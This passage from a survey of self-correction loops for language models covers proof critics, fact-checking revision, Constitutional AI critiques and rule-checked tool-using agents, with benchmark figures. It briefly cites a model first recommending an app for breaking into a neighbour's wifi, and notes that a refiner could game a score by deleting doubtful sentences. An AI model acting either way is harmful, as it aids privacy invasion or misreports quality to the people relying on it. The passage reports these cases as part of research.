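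This makes a stricter critic more valuable. A third system, OSVerify, splits the critic's work between one agent that proposes possible errors in a proof and another that decides whether each is real. Its developers compared it with other critics by measuring how many faulty proofs each rejected while rejecting at most 5 percent of the sound ones. All the critics used gpt-oss-120b, deliberately chosen as a weak model. On 94 solutions to research-level problems, a vote among 16 ordinary checks rejected 35.9 percent of the faulty proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58.0 percent. A single ordinary check could meet the 5 percent limit only by accepting every proof. The set had only 35 sound proofs, so the limit allowed just one sound proof to be rejected.

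With stronger models, OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's own review had missed them, though the main conclusions still held after the corrections.

### Factual writing

In factual writing, y is a passage and f is outside evidence. RARR (Gao et al., 2022) can check a passage from any generator. A model writes questions that cover the claims in the passage, and a search engine finds pages that may answer them. The model then compares each claim with the evidence and edits the passage only where the two disagree. The process ends when the model has worked through the questions.

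Suppose a passage wrongly gives 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. RARR might generate a question about the opening date, find a page that gives 1889, and change the year. CRITIC also uses search, but it writes a new answer, while RARR is designed to leave the rest of the text unchanged. To evaluate RARR, Gao and colleagues measured how well the sources supported the revised text and how much of the original it preserved. Without the second measure, a refiner could score well by deleting every doubtful sentence.

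In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare RARR with other self-correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise sets of right and wrong answers. On HotpotQA, RARR corrected 51.3 percent of the wrong answers and made 4.5 percent of the right ones wrong. The figures for CoVe, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions without a search engine, were 52.1 and 6.7 percent.

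That small difference in the corruption rate matters because 88.3 percent of Claude's first answers on this test were correct. If the same rates applied to those answers, RARR would raise accuracy by about 2 points (0.117 × 0.513 − 0.883 × 0.045) and CoVe by only about 0.2. Most of the advantage of searching would come from making fewer correct answers wrong.

### Harmful requests

Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) uses written principles to judge harmfulness, because there is no correct answer to check a reply against. The task x is a request meant to draw out a harmful reply, and y is the reply. The system picks a principle from a list and asks the same model to criticise y according to that principle, then revise it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app for it. In its critique, the model notes that this would invade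 the neighbour's privacy, and in its revision it advises the user not to do it.

The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, even if a reply could be judged good enough sooner. Fine-tuning on the revised replies then teaches the model to give such a reply directly, so users don't have to wait for a critique and a revision.

Bai and colleagues found that replies became less harmful with successive revisions, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, and that most of the improvement came from the first revision. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique, but critiques helped small models. With a large model, a critique is therefore mainly useful for showing people why a reply was changed. The researchers measured helpfulness separately because a revision can make a reply harmless by making it useless.

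### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by searching a database or updating a record. Its draft y is the next action instead of a finished text. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks in which the agent must also obey rules, about seven kinds per task. A rule may limit the number of tool calls, require authorisation before the agent reads certain data, or specify the format of the final answer.

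The critic is a set of programs that check each action against the rules. If the action complies, the system carries it out. If not, the agent receives a detailed report, which may say, for example, which tool it must call first, and can try again. This check comes before the tool runs, which matters because an agent can rewrite a sentence but may be unable to restore a deleted record. The task ends when the agent gives a compliant final answer or runs out of rounds.

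Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36 percent of the violations that the checks reported. The other eight models each corrected less than 60 percent, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57 percent. Since programs produced the reports from explicit rules, the low rates mostly reflect how well the models refine. When they reasoned at length before acting, some models, including Claude, also changed correct parameters while fixing others.

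A model can do well by correcting its errors or by making fewer of them. Ye and colleagues counted how many tasks each model solved, and how many of those it solved without ever breaking a rule. With extended reasoning, Claude solved 34.2 percent of the tasks, but only 14.8 percent without a violation, so more than half of its successes depended on a correction. GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks, 24.5 percent, but solved 18.2 percent without a violation. If every rejected action adds delay or expense, GPT-5.2 may be the better choice even though it is worse at revising.

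### The tasks compared

| Task | Draft y | Critic | Feedback f | The loop ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | program | test run and the model | results and an explanation | the tests pass or the turns run out |
| Searching for programs | program | evaluator program | score | the budget runs out |
| Logic puzzles | ASP program | solver and the model | solver output and a verdict | the model passes the result or revisions run out |
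| Proof in words | written proof | prompted or trained verifier | list of faults, sometimes a score | the checks find no faults or attempts run out |
| Proof in Lean | formal proof | Lean's kernel | error message | the proof checks or the agent gives up |
| Factual writing | passage | search engine and the model | evidence and a verdict on each claim | no questions remain |
| Harmful requests | reply | the same model with a principle | written critique | a fixed number of rounds has passed |
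| Using tools | next action | programs that check rules | report of violations | a final answer complies or the rounds run out |

The critics vary much more than the refiners, and none of them checks everything that matters. A test run covers only the chosen inputs, a solver does not check whether the translation is correct, and Lean does not check whether the theorem statement is the intended one. As the loop removes the errors that a check can detect, the errors it misses make up a growing share of those that remain, as the ASP programs illustrate. Where no mechanical check exists, the proof systems repeat an unreliable check many times and sometimes return no answer.

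CorrectBench allows a comparison of the same methods across tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several models from early 2025 and before, on about 100 questions per test:

| Test | First answer | CoVe | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.0 | 69.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
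| GPQA | 18.6 | 37.4 | 19.3 | 26.9 | 36.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.2 | 67.6 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| MATH | 75.1 | 79.3 | 65.0 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 72.7 | 77.0 | – | – | 77.4 |

Reflexion is the clearest example of how much outside evidence can matter. Without tools, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on four of the five tests, but with tools it raised accuracy on all five. CoVe also uses no tools, but it improved every score except CommonSenseQA. This may be partly because it breaks the check into smaller questions, since Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks that can be divided this way.

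Some of the gains also reflect weak first answers. On GPQA, guessing among four options would score 25 percent, but the first answers averaged 18.6 percent, which suggests that many were unusable for some reason other than a lack of knowledge. On GSM8K, prompting the models to reason step by step gave 92.0 percent, almost the same as CoVe.

Tie and colleagues also measured calls and tokens on 150 MATH problems. A direct answer took one call and was right 68.5 percent of the time. RARR took two calls and reached 76.3 percent, and RATT, which combines searches with a branching line of reasoning, took three and reached 78.7 percent. Their efficiency measure multiplies tokens by calls, which suggests that the token counts are per call. If so, a direct answer used 791 tokens in total, RARR 1,066 and RATT 6,555. RATT used about six times as many tokens as RARR to gain 2.4 points, or fewer than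 four problems in 150. That many tokens would have been enough for a majority vote over eight direct answers, which the comparison does not include.
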